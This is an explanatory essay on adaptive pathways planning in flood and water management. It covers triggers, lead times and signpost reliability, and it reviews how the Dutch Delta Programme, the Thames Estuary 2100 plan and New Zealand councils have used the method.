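A pathway map can look like a decision tree, which the planners of London's flood defences used. In a standard decision tree, the analyst assigns a probability to each chance event, then works backwards from the ends of the branches, keeping the option with the best expected value at each choice. The result is one recommended first step. A pathway map has no probabilities, and it shows a switch to a new policy when the old one misses its target, whereas the analyst with the tree would switch as soon as doing so had a better expected value. A planner who follows the map too literally might therefore keep a policy until it misses its target, even though an earlier change would be cheaper.

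Real options analysis takes from finance the idea that the right to do something later, without the obligation, has a value. Dutch analysts have used it for the fresh water supply of the country's south-western delta. In the town example, the ban on building gives the town such a right. If there is a 50% chance that the town will need the wider river, the ban saves 31 million euros on average and costs 20 million, for a net value of 11 million. The map would show only that the route to a wider river stays open.

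The calculation requires a probability, and under deep uncertainty the parties may not agree on one, but they may not need to. If one official puts the chance at 40% and another at 80%, both estimates are above the break-even point of about one in three, so both officials should support the ban. Real options analysis can therefore usefully supplement a map even when nobody trusts its exact result.

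Robust decision making, which grew out of the work of Lempert and his co-authors at RAND, is closer to DAPP. The analyst tests a candidate plan in thousands of simulated futures without assigning them probabilities. She then uses a statistical program to find the conditions the bad outcomes share, revises the plan to deal with them, and tests it again.

Kwakkel and colleagues applied this method to the same flood problem as their 2016 pathway search. Without any new policy, total damage over a century exceeded 50 billion euros in 972 of 5,000 futures. Severe climate change combined with urban growth accounted for 91% of these. The researchers then tested 14 policies in 70,000 model runs and arrived at one adaptive plan. Under it, the government would first build dikes for a flood expected once in 500 years, and raise them to a once-in-1,000-years standard if river measurements indicated severe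 climate change.

The pathway search tested 1,000 pathways in 200,000 runs and returned 11. The only solution that appeared in both sets of results was raising the dikes to the once-in-1,000-years standard. Kwakkel and his co-authors attribute the small overlap partly to the rules for switching. In the pathway search, a new measure started only after a flood of a certain size, while the other plan responded to a warning sign before any flood.

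The experiment doesn't isolate the difference between the two methods. When the researchers scored the robust decision making plan on the pathway search's criteria, none of the 11 pathways beat it on all of them. The pathway search, though larger, had missed this competitive plan because nobody had included the warning sign it used among the search's rules.

Kwakkel and his co-authors conclude that the methods complement each other. Robust decision making was better at identifying the conditions under which a plan fails, which helps planners decide what to monitor. But it gives the analyst little guidance on which plan to try next, so another analyst might have ended up with a different plan. The pathway search covered far more sequences but could use only measures and rules specified in advance. The researchers suggest that planners could draft pathways first and then stress-test them, or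 start with the stress tests and build pathways around the failures they find.

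## Signposts, triggers and lead times

To use a pathway map, officials have to notice in time that they will need to switch from one action to another. They monitor variables called signposts and start a prepared action when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger. In the river-mouth city, the signpost could be sea level, and the trigger could be the height at which the city starts work on a barrier.

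A trigger is easy to confuse with an adaptation tipping point because both may be sea levels. Planners set the trigger lower so that the next policy is working by the time the current one reaches its tipping point. They can also base the trigger on a different variable if it gives an earlier or clearer warning.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of signpost. Performance signposts, such as yearly flood damage, measure how well a policy is meeting its objective. Environment signposts, such as sea level, measure the outside conditions that threaten it. Flood damage matters more to residents, but it also rises when people build more houses near the river, so it is harder to tell from damage alone what has changed.

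### How early a trigger has to come

Lead time is the time from deciding on an action to the action taking effect. It includes studies, preparation and construction, and it is longer if engineers first have to remove whatever is in the way. There is also a delay in detection. Sea level varies from year to year, so officials need several years of measurements before they can be confident that it has passed a certain height. The latest moment at which the sea can pass the trigger is therefore:

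latest trigger time = tipping time − lead time − detection delay

Suppose a city's storm-surge barrier is adequate for up to 60 centimetres of sea-level rise. The sea has risen 20 centimetres so far and is rising by 8 millimetres a year, so it will reach 60 centimetres in 50 years. A new barrier has a lead time of 25 years, and officials need 5 years to detect that the sea has reached the trigger level. The latest trigger time is therefore 50 − 25 − 5 = 20 years from now, when the sea will have risen a total of 36 centimetres. Officials confirm that rise in year 25, which is the decision point, and the new barrier is ready in year 50.

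If the sea is rising by 16 millimetres a year, the old barrier will last only 25 more years, and the latest trigger time was five years ago, when the sea passed 12 centimetres.

In general, the trigger is c − r(L + D), where c is the tipping point, r the rate of rise, L the lead time and D the detection delay. A fixed trigger therefore assumes a rate of change. If the city sets its trigger at 36 centimetres and the rate turns out differently, the new barrier comes too early or too late:

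| Rate of rise | Sea reaches 36 cm | New barrier is ready | Old barrier fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm a year | Year 40 | Year 70 | Year 100 | 30 years early |
| 8 mm a year | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 50 | On time |
| 16 mm a year | Year 10 | Year 40 | Year 25 | 15 years late |

A new climate scenario doesn't change a tipping point, but planners have to recalculate the trigger. This dependence on forecasts weakens one of the method's main attractions. A city needs some estimate of how fast the sea will rise to decide when to start on its next barrier, even though it can know what sea level the current one can withstand without a forecast.

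It could base the trigger on the rate as well, and start when the remaining rise divided by the current rate falls to 30 years. That works if the rate is steady. But suppose the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year now, and that rate increases by 0.2 millimetres a year each year. The old barrier then fails in about 35 years, so the trigger should come in about 5 years. The rule based on the current rate would trigger in about 11 years, 6 years late. The fixed trigger of 36 centimetres would be 12 years late.

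A more dependable remedy is to shorten the lead time. Suppose design and land purchase take ten of the 25 years and construction takes the other fifteen. If the city starts the design and land purchase today as an enabling action, it can begin building in year 10. Even at 16 millimetres a year, it would then finish in year 25, just as the old barrier fails. However, it would have to pay now for a design and a strip of land that it may not need for decades.

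Each possible next step has its own trigger, because lead times differ. If raising the existing dikes would take 10 years instead of 25, its trigger at 8 millimetres a year would be 48 centimetres. A council that does nothing between 36 and 48 centimetres has in effect rejected the barrier, perhaps without ever voting on it. It could still build one, but Haasnoot and colleagues point out that officials who decide after the decision point have to accept a period in which the target is not met. (The same rule applies wherever a response takes time, including in AI.)

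### Missed signals and false alarms

A signal is timely if it leaves enough time to prepare and carry out the next action. It is reliable if it rarely appears when nothing has changed (a false alarm) and rarely fails to appear when something has (a missed signal).

Suppose officials fear that climate change has doubled the yearly chance of a certain flood from 1% to 2%. They plan to count floods over the next 20 years and consider two possible triggers. If each year is independent of the last, the chances of error are:

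| Trigger | False alarm, if the yearly chance is still 1% | Missed signal, if it is now 2% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flood | 18% | 67% |
| At least two floods | 2% | 94% |

The stricter trigger almost eliminates false alarms but nearly always misses the change. The looser one still misses it two times out of three. Officials could reduce both kinds of error by watching for longer, but the signal would then come later.

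How strong a signal must be depends on the action it will trigger. A false alarm may lead a city to build a barrier decades too early, while a missed signal may leave it unprotected. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by statistical significance: strong below 5%, moderate between 5% and 15%, and weak up to 25%. A weak signal is enough for research or preparation, but a large investment normally calls for a strong one. If the investment takes 20 or 30 years to complete, officials may still have to act on a weak signal.

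A significance level of 5% means that a stable climate would produce such a trend one time in twenty. At one point, the 2018 paper wrongly describes this as a 95% probability that the climate is changing.

Officials thus partly choose the detection delay in the lead-time rule. If those in the river-mouth city insisted on 15 years of confirming measurements instead of 5, they would have to lower the trigger from 36 to 28 centimetres. If a response takes so long to carry out that no signal could come in time, officials have to decide without one.

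### Why rare floods make poor signals

Floods seem the natural thing to monitor because governments judge flood policy by them. In *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management*, Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015) tested whether floods would give a usable warning on the Rhine. They generated 20 series of daily river flow from 2001 to 2100 for a stable climate, differing only in the order of wet and dry years. They then gradually altered each series to represent moderate (1°C of warming by 2100) and strong (2°C) climate change.

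For each signpost, a series gave a signal when its value fell outside the range of the 20 stable-climate series. In the strong scenario, the results were:

| Signpost | Half of the series give a signal by | All give a signal by |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow from July to October | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days a year with flow below 1,200 m³ per second | 2029 | 2050 |
| Times the national drought committee would be active | 2065 | 2079 |
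| Low flow expected once in 10 years | 2078 | 2096 |
| Peak flow expected once in 10 years | 2050 | Not by 2100 |
| Average flow from December to March | Not by 2100 | Not by 2100 |

Average dry-season flow gave a signal more than 50 years before the once-in-10-years low flow did. The researchers calculated that low flow from the preceding 30 years, in which such an event happens only about three times, so one unusual year could change the estimate a lot. In some series, a signal appeared and later disappeared.

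A good signpost has a trend that is large compared with its yearly variation, so an average is not always the better choice. Average flow in the wet season did worse than peak flow because winters vary so much that the trend is hard to see.

The dates also depend on the test. In the 2018 paper, a significance test detected the signal from average summer flow around 2035 to 2045, ten to twenty years later than the comparison of ranges did. The comparison of ranges can also give false alarms, because even in an unchanged climate a new series would have a 1 in 21 chance of being drier than all 20 others at any given time.

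In the moderate scenario, fewer than half of the series ever gave a signal for any of the low-flow signposts, but officials could not conclude from this that their policies were safe. In another part of the study, the current flood policy for the IJsselmeer failed after about 30 years under the same scenario, partly because rising sea level makes it harder to drain the lake at low tide. For that policy, officials would need to monitor the sea as well as the river.

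When the variable that matters is too erratic to show a trend clearly, planners can monitor a substitute. The storm-surge barriers near Rotterdam rarely close, but storms set off the alarm for a possible closure more often, so a change in the number of alarms is likely to show up sooner. Planners can also track global mean sea level, which varies less than the level on the Dutch coast. A change in extreme river flows is easier to detect in the combined records of ten rivers in north-western Europe than in the Rhine's record alone.

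Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that low summer flow could even be one of the signals for flood measures, because in the strong scenario summer flows fall while winter peaks rise. Summer flow can substitute for winter peaks only if the two change together in this way. In the moderate scenario used for the IJsselmeer plan, both winters and summers become slightly wetter, so winter floods could become more frequent without any fall in summer flow. Officials who relied on summer flow would miss the change.

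### Floods persuade people more than trends do

The statistically best signpost may not be the one that persuades people to act. Haasnoot and colleagues showed workshop participants, who included students and water professionals, a century of simulated river flow in stages. Almost none wanted to act after seeing the flow up to 2025 or 2050, but all did after two large peaks appeared before 2075. No further peaks came by 2100, and some participants concluded that they had invested too late or in the wrong measures.

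The researchers also ran a game in which groups managed a fictional river, and played the same few series more than 50 times. In one series, two floods in the first 20 years led players to pay for major flood protection, but no more floods followed. In a session with policy analysts from the Delta Programme, the first 50 years passed without serious flooding, although the series included strong climate change. One analyst said that nothing was happening and no measures were needed, but two extreme peaks came between 2055 and 2060.

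These players worked professionally on long-term water policy, yet they still waited for a flood before acting. They also couldn't tell which series included climate change, though many tried to judge by the peaks. A game is weak evidence of how a ministry would behave, since the players had no hydrologists to advise them and lost nothing if they were wrong. But the researchers note that Dutch water managers in the past century also mostly responded to floods and droughts after they happened.

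Planners therefore need some signposts that give early warning and others that convince people. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend monitoring several together, because officials will find a fall in summer flow more credible if drought damage is rising too. They add that analysts must correct for overlap, since two gauges on the same river don't provide twice the evidence. A longer list also costs more and is harder to interpret, so *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* includes both completeness and parsimony among its criteria.

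### Four prepared responses

A trigger is useful only if officials know what to do when it comes. The obvious response is to start the next policy on the pathway. Haasnoot and colleagues also adopted a set of responses from Adaptive Policymaking, which researchers now call dynamic adaptive planning:

- Defensive actions protect the plan without changing it. If developers challenge the ban on building where the barrier may go, the city defends the ban in court or buys the land.
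- Corrective actions adjust the plan. If a dike is sinking faster than expected, the city raises it ahead of schedule.
- Capitalising actions use an opportunity. If the port is about to rebuild its quays, the city pays to have them built higher at the same time.
- A full reassessment replaces the plan if necessary. The city starts one when an assumption the plan depends on has clearly failed, for example because the sea is rising faster than in any of its scenarios.

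Planners can work out the details of defensive, corrective and capitalising actions in advance, but not those of a reassessment, which responds to something their analysis left out. For a reassessment, they can only decide beforehand what would make them reopen the plan and who would do the work.

A trigger reached early can call for more than the planned response. Suppose the sea reaches 36 centimetres in 10 years instead of 20. If the city only starts building as planned, the barrier will be ready 15 years late. The early date is evidence that the assumed rate was wrong, so the city should also review its other triggers and look for a faster response than a new barrier. To notice that a trigger is arriving early, planners need to record the values they expect along the way as well as the final threshold.

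### Who monitors and who decides

The Dutch Delta Programme set up a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy. They watch for outside developments that might require the government to implement or change the plan. A separate group checks whether agencies have carried out the agreed measures and whether these work. The experts get much of their data from others, such as the regional programmes that record how often the storm-surge barriers close or on how many winter days the IJsselmeer cannot drain.

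Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, asked who should monitor what, when and for whom. To study the IJsselmeer's fresh water supply, they interviewed six people from national and regional water authorities, the Delta Programme, a nature organisation and a farmers' organisation. The interviewees easily listed assumptions that could prove wrong, but struggled to name the values at which they would want to act. One proposed trigger was the lake "frequently" failing to meet the regions' needs, with no figure for how often. The nature organisation would accept no decline in species, because by the time anyone noticed a decline it would be too late.

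Hermans and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two kinds of question. Technical triggers concern how the system works, such as how much climate change the current measures can handle, and scientists can answer these questions with enough study. Political triggers concern what people will accept, such as how many dry summers farmers should put up with or how slowly an agency may carry out its promises. Public officials have to settle these, and they may prefer not to, because publishing a number leaves them less flexibility in dealing with voters and other organisations.

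The people who monitor are often not the people who decide. Only the national government can decide to store more water in the IJsselmeer, and Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency, would then do the work. Regional and local water users would have to decide whether to accept shortages instead. Local organisations have much of the relevant information, and collecting it costs them money even when others make the decisions. Hermans and his co-authors therefore argue that those who supply the data should also get something out of it. (People with a stake in a decision may also try to influence the measurements.)

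### Triggers for action and triggers for discussion

Researchers define triggers differently. In the 2013 version of DAPP, officials carry out a specified action when a trigger is reached. For Hermans and colleagues, a trigger means that officials need to act or reconsider. The difference is large in practice because reconsidering takes time and can end in a decision to do nothing.

The Dutch government has so far used signals mainly to start discussion and research. The Signal Group warned in 2017 that the sea might rise faster and higher than the Delta Programme's scenarios assumed. Officials commissioned studies of the consequences but did not speed up or change the measures. The programme has also mostly avoided numerical triggers. It treats a detected trend or change in frequency as the signal.

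That is a reasonable response to an uncertain warning, but planners have to include the time it takes in the lead-time rule. Some of the people consulted about the Dutch monitoring system doubted it was necessary, since the government already reviews its plans every six years. In the river-mouth city, a signal that came just after a review could go unreviewed for six years. If the council then debated for five years, the total delay would grow by 11 years, and the trigger would have to be lowered from 36 centimetres to about 27.

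A trigger that starts an action directly avoids this delay and makes it harder for officials to postpone an unpopular decision. But the planners who set it may have misjudged the rate of change, or a better option may have appeared since. A later council can also usually repeal the rule. The city could use both kinds of trigger. The council would open the debate at 27 centimetres, and the city would start building as soon as its measurements confirmed a rise of 36 centimetres, unless the council had voted for something else.

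## What adaptive plans have achieved in flood and water management

There is plenty of evidence that adaptive pathways do well in computer models, as they did for the fictional Waas, and that governments have adopted the method. There is also some evidence that officials using it made decisions they would otherwise have made differently or later. The results that matter most are fewer floods and water shortages, or the same protection for less money, and there is almost no evidence of these.

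### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme, which began in 2010, uses a flexible approach called adaptive delta management. Its partners in national, regional and local government review the long-term strategy every six years. They began the second review in mid-2023, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, by the regional water board HHNK.

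Co Verdaas, the Delta commissioner, presented the results to the government on 7 September 2026 and concluded that the country could not continue on its current course. His recommendations appear in Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) ("Life in the Dutch delta is going to change profoundly"). He wants the government to start preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier, because the climate is changing faster than planners had foreseen. He also wants it to reserve land along the rivers to widen them at bottlenecks, and to adjust the level of the IJsselmeer in steps. In some places, people will have to accept salty ground and farm differently.

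This would be a large change of course, but no trigger prompted it. The review was due in 2026 regardless of the measurements, and the partners based it on new research and on developments since the programme began.

The Dutch do have thresholds for some of their infrastructure. As the sea rises, they can drain less and less surplus water into it through sluices at low tide, and eventually have to pump all of it out. A 2026 letter from the water ministry, on the parliamentary documents site 1848.nl, gives the sea-level rise from which each site will depend entirely on pumps:

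| Site | Sea-level rise |
|---|---|
| IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast | 0.4 m |
| Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer | 0.8–1.0 m |
| Krammer locks, in the south-western delta | 1.5 m |
| Bath, in the south-western delta | about 2.5 m |

These are adaptation tipping points, though not called that, and they have brought one of the benefits the method's inventors hoped for. When the national climate scenarios changed recently, the government told parliament, in a note published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that its findings about sea-level rise still stood, and only the range of dates when the sea might reach each level had shifted.

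The dates for decisions are less settled. In 2025, the ministry commissioned a report on adaptation pathways for sea-level rise and asked ENW, a network of flood experts, to assess another report on the timing of the decisions. ENW gave its advice, *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging*, in February 2026. So more than fifteen years after the programme began, officials were still working out when they would have to decide on the largest works.

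Officials are further behind on fresh water. The summary of the latest plan, Deltaprogramma (2026), lists setting goals for water availability as one of the tasks ahead. Officials had earlier given up trying to say when the next round of freshwater measures would come because they lacked precise goals.

Carrying out the measures has also been slow. The Dutch court of audit's report on the freshwater programme, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) ("Concerns about fresh water"), found that nearly three quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase (2015 to 2021) had fallen behind schedule. The auditors concluded that delays were making measures more expensive and letting damage accumulate, and that the minister was giving too little direction.

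### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its plan for the Thames in 2012. The estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of property. The best known, the Thames Barrier, was almost 40 years old in 2021 and had closed nearly 200 times, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

The Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, and the people and property at risk. According to its 2016 *Thames Estuary 2100* review, some of these show whether the estuary is changing in ways planners did not expect, and so whether the planned measures need to be reconsidered. The Agency checks the indicators every five years, most recently in 2026, and reviews the whole plan every ten.

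The Environment Agency carried out the ten-year check with support from the University of Southampton and found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the last few decades. Most defences were still in good condition, but climate change was making them deteriorate faster, according to the Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*.

The Agency then revised the plan itself and brought two deadlines forward. According to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Agency and its partners now have to adapt the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050 instead of 2065, and decide by 2040 instead of 2050 what will replace the barrier. Under the schedule in *Taking an adaptive approach*, the replacement must be in place by 2070, which leaves 30 years to design and build it.

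Of all these records, this is the clearest example of officials monitoring conditions and then changing a decision. They did not switch pathways, however, since every option for replacing the barrier remains open. The new deadlines are set as dates rather than sea levels, so the Agency has to keep correcting them. A government with a conventional plan could also have moved its deadlines at a ten-year review. The adaptive design contributed a list of indicators chosen in advance and several options for replacing the barrier that were still available when the outlook worsened.

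### Coastal planning in New Zealand

In New Zealand, local councils do most of the planning for coastal hazards, and there is no single plan like these. The national guidance they use has centred on DAPP since 2017. It draws on work by councils such as Auckland and Thames-Coromandel, a coastal district on the North Island. It explains how to design early warning signals, triggers and thresholds for local conditions, so monitoring is largely local.

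Researchers and practitioners met in Wellington in March 2023 to discuss ten years of this work. Communities on the North Island were still cleaning up after Cyclone Gabrielle at the time (Lawrence, 2023, *A Decade of Dynamic Adaptive Decision-making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand*).

Lawrence, Gallop and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation*, reviewed the same decade. New Zealanders had applied the method to many kinds of decision, but the review describes a persistent "implementation gap" in which people know a good deal about the likely effects of climate change but seldom act in advance. They consider planning methods like DAPP a key part of the remedy. That may be right, but the gap remains after ten years of using the method, which suggests that something other than planning technique is holding councils back.

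There appears to be no documented case in these three places of officials switching pathways because a trigger was reached, so the central mechanism of DAPP seems to remain untried in the places that have used it longest. This is only weak evidence against the method, because the plans are just ten to fifteen years old and many of the tipping points they prepare for are decades away, so few triggers should have been reached yet.

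### What a decade of studies found

For their 2024 review, Haasnoot and colleagues collected 1,442 papers that cited at least one of three founding works on adaptive pathways. They narrowed these to 355 that used "pathway" and "adapt" in the title, abstract or keywords. After screening these and adding 26 papers from other sources, they had 238 to study in depth. They coded each paper for where, why and how researchers had used the approach, and what it had contributed to decisions. They relied mostly on their own experience and on planning documents to assess those contributions.

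Of the 238 papers, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of those involved the people affected. The reviewers caution that this doesn't mean a plan resulted. Coastal management was the most common subject, with 50 papers, and few applications were in Africa or South America.

Most of the literature covers designing pathways, and little of it covers monitoring conditions or putting the pathways to use. Only 18 papers named indicators to watch, and 13 set values that would trigger an action, typically so that a model could generate pathways.

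Uptake is easier to document. The reviewers found guidance on the approach from governments, development banks and industry bodies, and PreventionWeb counts more than 20 such documents. But guidance shows only that an organisation recommends a method. A separate survey of coastal adaptation in 61 regions, which the reviewers cite, found studies resembling pathways planning in eight, mostly in rich countries.

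Few pathways anywhere have been fully carried out, and the reviewers give three reasons. Planning law and procedures mostly assume a fixed plan. Politicians are reluctant to leave developers uncertain about what they may build. Developers want quick returns from officials who face short political cycles. In the United States, the law allows agencies to write adaptive water plans, but courts have rejected some because they did not specify how the agency would meet its legal duties.

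The evidence that pathways planning changed decisions consists mostly of individual cases. When planners in the Delta Programme tried the approach, they realised they had unknowingly favoured certain combinations of dike height and river width, and concluded that they had more options than they had thought. In another case, officials learned from the exercise how uncertain sea-level rise was, then used that uncertainty to justify a fixed solution. They cited legal constraints and didn't want to prescribe future actions they might be unable to enforce.

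Three of the four reviewers are among the method's main developers or promoters, which gave them access to practitioners and perhaps also a favourable view of the method. The sample is also biased, because a council that tried pathways planning and then abandoned it would probably not publish a paper citing the founding works.

### Why one plan cannot prove a method

James Dewar, who led the development of assumption-based planning, pointed out that the success of a single plan cannot prove that the method used to make it works. Testing the method would require a competing plan, made by another method and carried out in parallel under the same conditions. A country can carry out only one plan for its coastline, so nobody can run that comparison.

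In the summer of 2026, for example, the Netherlands had a drought that the government described to parliament as one of the most intense in the country's history (1848.nl, *Verzamelbrief Water*, 2026). Dutch authorities had set aside €800 million for freshwater measures between 2021 and 2027, such as storing water and letting streams meander again. Deltaprogramma reports that the problems would have been considerably greater without these measures.

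The claim is plausible, although it comes from the organisation responsible for the programme. If true, it supports water storage and meandering streams rather than adaptive planning, because planners with a fixed plan could have chosen the same measures. The audit suggests that they might have benefited more from finishing the earlier measures on time.

One competing plan would not settle the question either, because floods are rare. Suppose two similar cities, far enough apart that their floods are independent, use different planning methods. The fixed plan leaves its city with a 1% yearly chance of a serious flood, and the adaptive plan halves that to 0.5%. After 50 years, the possible results are:

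| Result after 50 years | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the city with the fixed plan has flooded | 31% |
| Only the city with the adaptive plan has flooded | 13% |
| Both have flooded, or neither has | 56% |

More than half the time, the comparison would show no difference, and about one time in eight it would favour the worse method. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 110 such pairs of cities. They would also have to assign the methods at random, because pathways planning is most common in places with money, expertise and a long tradition of water management, and those places would probably do better than average with any method.

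Computer models provide weaker but still useful evidence. Researchers can run an adaptive plan and a fixed plan through the same futures, which is the parallel test Dewar had in mind. But simulated managers act as soon as the rule's conditions are met, while real ones debate, run out of money or finish late. The model therefore shows what an adaptive plan could achieve if people carried it out as written.

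Researchers can also test the parts of a plan separately. They can check whether officials noticed a change in time, whether an action took as long as planners had assumed, and whether the land they reserved is still empty. Good results on every part would not prove that the whole method is better than another, but a bad result from even one plan can reveal a fault. The delays in the Dutch freshwater programme are one such result, whereas the earlier deadlines on the Thames suggest that the Environment Agency's monitoring works.

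### Small steps and postponed decisions

Critics say that pathways planning favours small steps. Most planners who use it start from today's policy and ask when it will fail, so they tend to look for the next measure that would keep the present system going. *Adaptation pathways* (Werners et al., 2021) distinguishes this threshold-based work from pathways designed to bring people together or to transform a system. Haasnoot and colleagues found few studies aimed at transformation. They add that the same is true of climate adaptation in general, so the bias may come more from the field than from the method.

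Their reply to the critics is that planners should test the present system under more extreme conditions, beyond 2100 and in unlikely but severe scenarios, until they see where it breaks down. For part of Miami, an analysis of this kind showed that flood structures could buy time but that the city would eventually have to change how it used the land. (Planners can also start from a desired future and combine backcasting with a pathway map.)

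The reply works only if planners choose severe enough conditions. According to the Dutch ministry, the current approach to flood protection could technically cope with at least 3 metres of sea-level rise. On a map that stopped at 2 metres, this approach would never reach a tipping point, and planners would have no reason to look for an alternative. The choice of target also matters. If the target is to protect every existing neighbourhood, moving people away from the coast fails by definition, even if it is sensible.

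Politicians may also call it flexibility when they are putting off a decision, which is easy to do because every adaptive plan contains decisions that can wait. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, pathways planning relieved local anxiety by showing that people did not have to do everything at once. This reassurance was useful if the remaining steps had dates and someone responsible for them, but otherwise it could have been harmful.

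Under the lead-time rule, waiting is reasonable, and not just postponement, as long as the latest trigger time has not passed and officials keep the later options available. On the Thames, the Environment Agency has brought its main decision forward by ten years. The Dutch case is harder to judge. The second review introduced what Deltaprogramma (2025) calls a development agenda, for large choices that the government cannot or need not make yet. Whether that is prudent will depend on the decision dates, which officials are still working out.

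### Paying for a plan that may change

Adaptive plans are awkward to fund. A government can commit the full budget for a fixed plan at the start, but under an adaptive plan it pays for monitoring and enabling actions now and relies on later governments to finance steps whose timing and cost are still unknown.

The Netherlands is unusually well prepared for long-term water management, with a dedicated law, a commissioner and a Delta Fund. But the 2025 Delta Programme reported that the commissioner did not consider the fund large enough for the necessary dike upgrades. A year later, he asked the government to review how it would organise and finance the work. In September 2026 he called for spending on water to rise from about 1% of national income, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*).

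Where funding is less secure, people may have good reason to reject a staged plan. On the Hutt River in New Zealand, an adaptive analysis showed that the authorities could spread flood measures over time. Residents asked instead for the largest step in the near term, which was to move homes and make room for the river. Money was available then but might not have been later, and they thought it unfair to keep the affected households waiting. A pathway map shows a later option as open if it is physically possible, but the residents also had to consider whether anyone would pay for it.

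### When different parties need different pathways

Haasnoot and colleagues concede that researchers often develop pathways as if a single planner were acting for everyone's good. In practice, a pathway that works well for one group in every scenario can work badly for another in all of them.

Rotterdam's harbour lies on an open connection between the rivers and the sea. Deltaprogramma warns that this opening may threaten the region's safety as the sea and river flows rise, and that it lets in salt water when the rivers are low. Closing it would have far-reaching consequences for the port. Suppose that, under any plausible sea-level rise, closing it would be best for farmers and nearby towns and keeping it open would be best for the port. Each side would then have a robust pathway, and monitoring would not help them agree.

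The reviewers recommend showing costs and benefits separately for each group and point to early research on pathways in which several parties act and respond to one another. They also report that involving residents has helped build trust in several places. These steps make a conflict easier to see and sometimes to negotiate, for example by compensating the port. If the parties cannot agree on the amount, the government still has to choose whose pathway to follow.

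## Backcasting and pathway maps compared

The record in water management can't yet show whether adaptive plans do better than fixed ones, so the case for replacing a backward chain with a pathway map rests mostly on argument. That argument has five premises:

1. The conditions between now and the goal are uncertain.
2. More than one route leads to the goal.
3. Planners can see that a route is failing while there is still time to act.
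4. They can still switch to another route when they see it.
5. Keeping the other routes open costs less than it saves.

A planner who accepts all five premises should draw a pathway map. But each premise is false in some situations, and one false premise is enough to remove the map's advantage over backcasting.

### Uncertain milestones

The chain for the city at the river mouth has five milestones, from a feasibility study in 2035 to a working barrier in 2070. Suppose each has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

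People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in such a sequence will happen. In a 1974 passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from the figure for a single step and adjust it too little. For the same reason, they underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, and both errors make a single chain of steps look better than it is.

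One objection is that milestones are rarely independent. A parliament that has paid for a study is more likely to pay for the barrier too. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls ignoring such links the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and put Trump's chance at 2%, roughly the chance of winning six coin tosses in a row. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance, but he probably erred in treating the last stages as no easier for a candidate who had passed the first four.

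The same correction applies to the city. Suppose the politics are equally likely to be favourable, giving each milestone a 95% chance, or unfavourable, giving each a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the whole chain now succeeds 44% of the time. The 33% estimate is therefore too low if the milestones depend on common conditions, though the plan is still more likely to fail than to succeed.

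Lovins's work on energy suggests another reply, that planners partly create the conditions they are uncertain about. If everyone expects the barrier to be built, contractors train staff for it and landowners sell earlier. This can make milestones that depend on people more likely to be met, but it does not affect sea level.

### A second route

Suppose the city could also become safe by moving its port and lowest neighbourhoods inland, and this route also has five independent milestones, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (1 − 0.33)^2, or 55%.

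The gain depends on the two routes failing for different reasons. If both need the same vote in parliament and the same few engineers, the second route may fail whenever the first does, and then it adds nothing. There are also cases in between:

| Assumption | One route | Two routes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All milestones are independent | 33% | 55% | 22 points |
| The routes share their first two milestones | 33% | 49% | 16 points |
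| Favourable or unfavourable politics affect every milestone | 44% | 58% | 14 points |
| Both routes always fail from the same causes | 33% | 33% | None |

A planner therefore gains more from one alternative with different weaknesses than from several variations on the first route. Real maps often show only a few routes. *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation* reports that the Thames plan has five main pathways, which together cover up to 4.2 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, and that the Dutch maps from 2014 show one or more preferred paths.

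A pathway map with one preferred path looks a lot like a backcasting chain. The practical difference is that the map also shows when planners would leave that path and where they would go.

Sometimes there is only one option, and Haasnoot and colleagues say pathways planning is unsuitable in that case. A planner may also think she has more options than she does, because it is easy to draw a pathway that no government would follow.

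### Noticing and switching in time

The figure of 55% assumes that the city always notices in time that the first route is failing, and that it can always still take the second. If q is the chance that both are true, the chance of reaching the goal is:

0.33 + 0.67 × q × 0.33

With q at 50%, this comes to 44%, so half of the gain is gone.

The backward chain has the advantage of producing very clear warnings. Anyone can check in 2035 whether the feasibility study exists, whereas a trend in river flow may take decades to emerge from the noise. Planners who use a map should therefore keep deadlines for the work they have started. But a missed deadline only shows that the work is late. The city could meet all five milestones and still open a barrier in 2070 that is too low for the sea it faces. To discover that problem earlier, the city has to monitor sea level as well as the project's progress.

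For some failures, neither kind of monitoring gives enough warning. The planner then gains little from having a second route, and may do better to spend the money on a larger safety margin for the first route.

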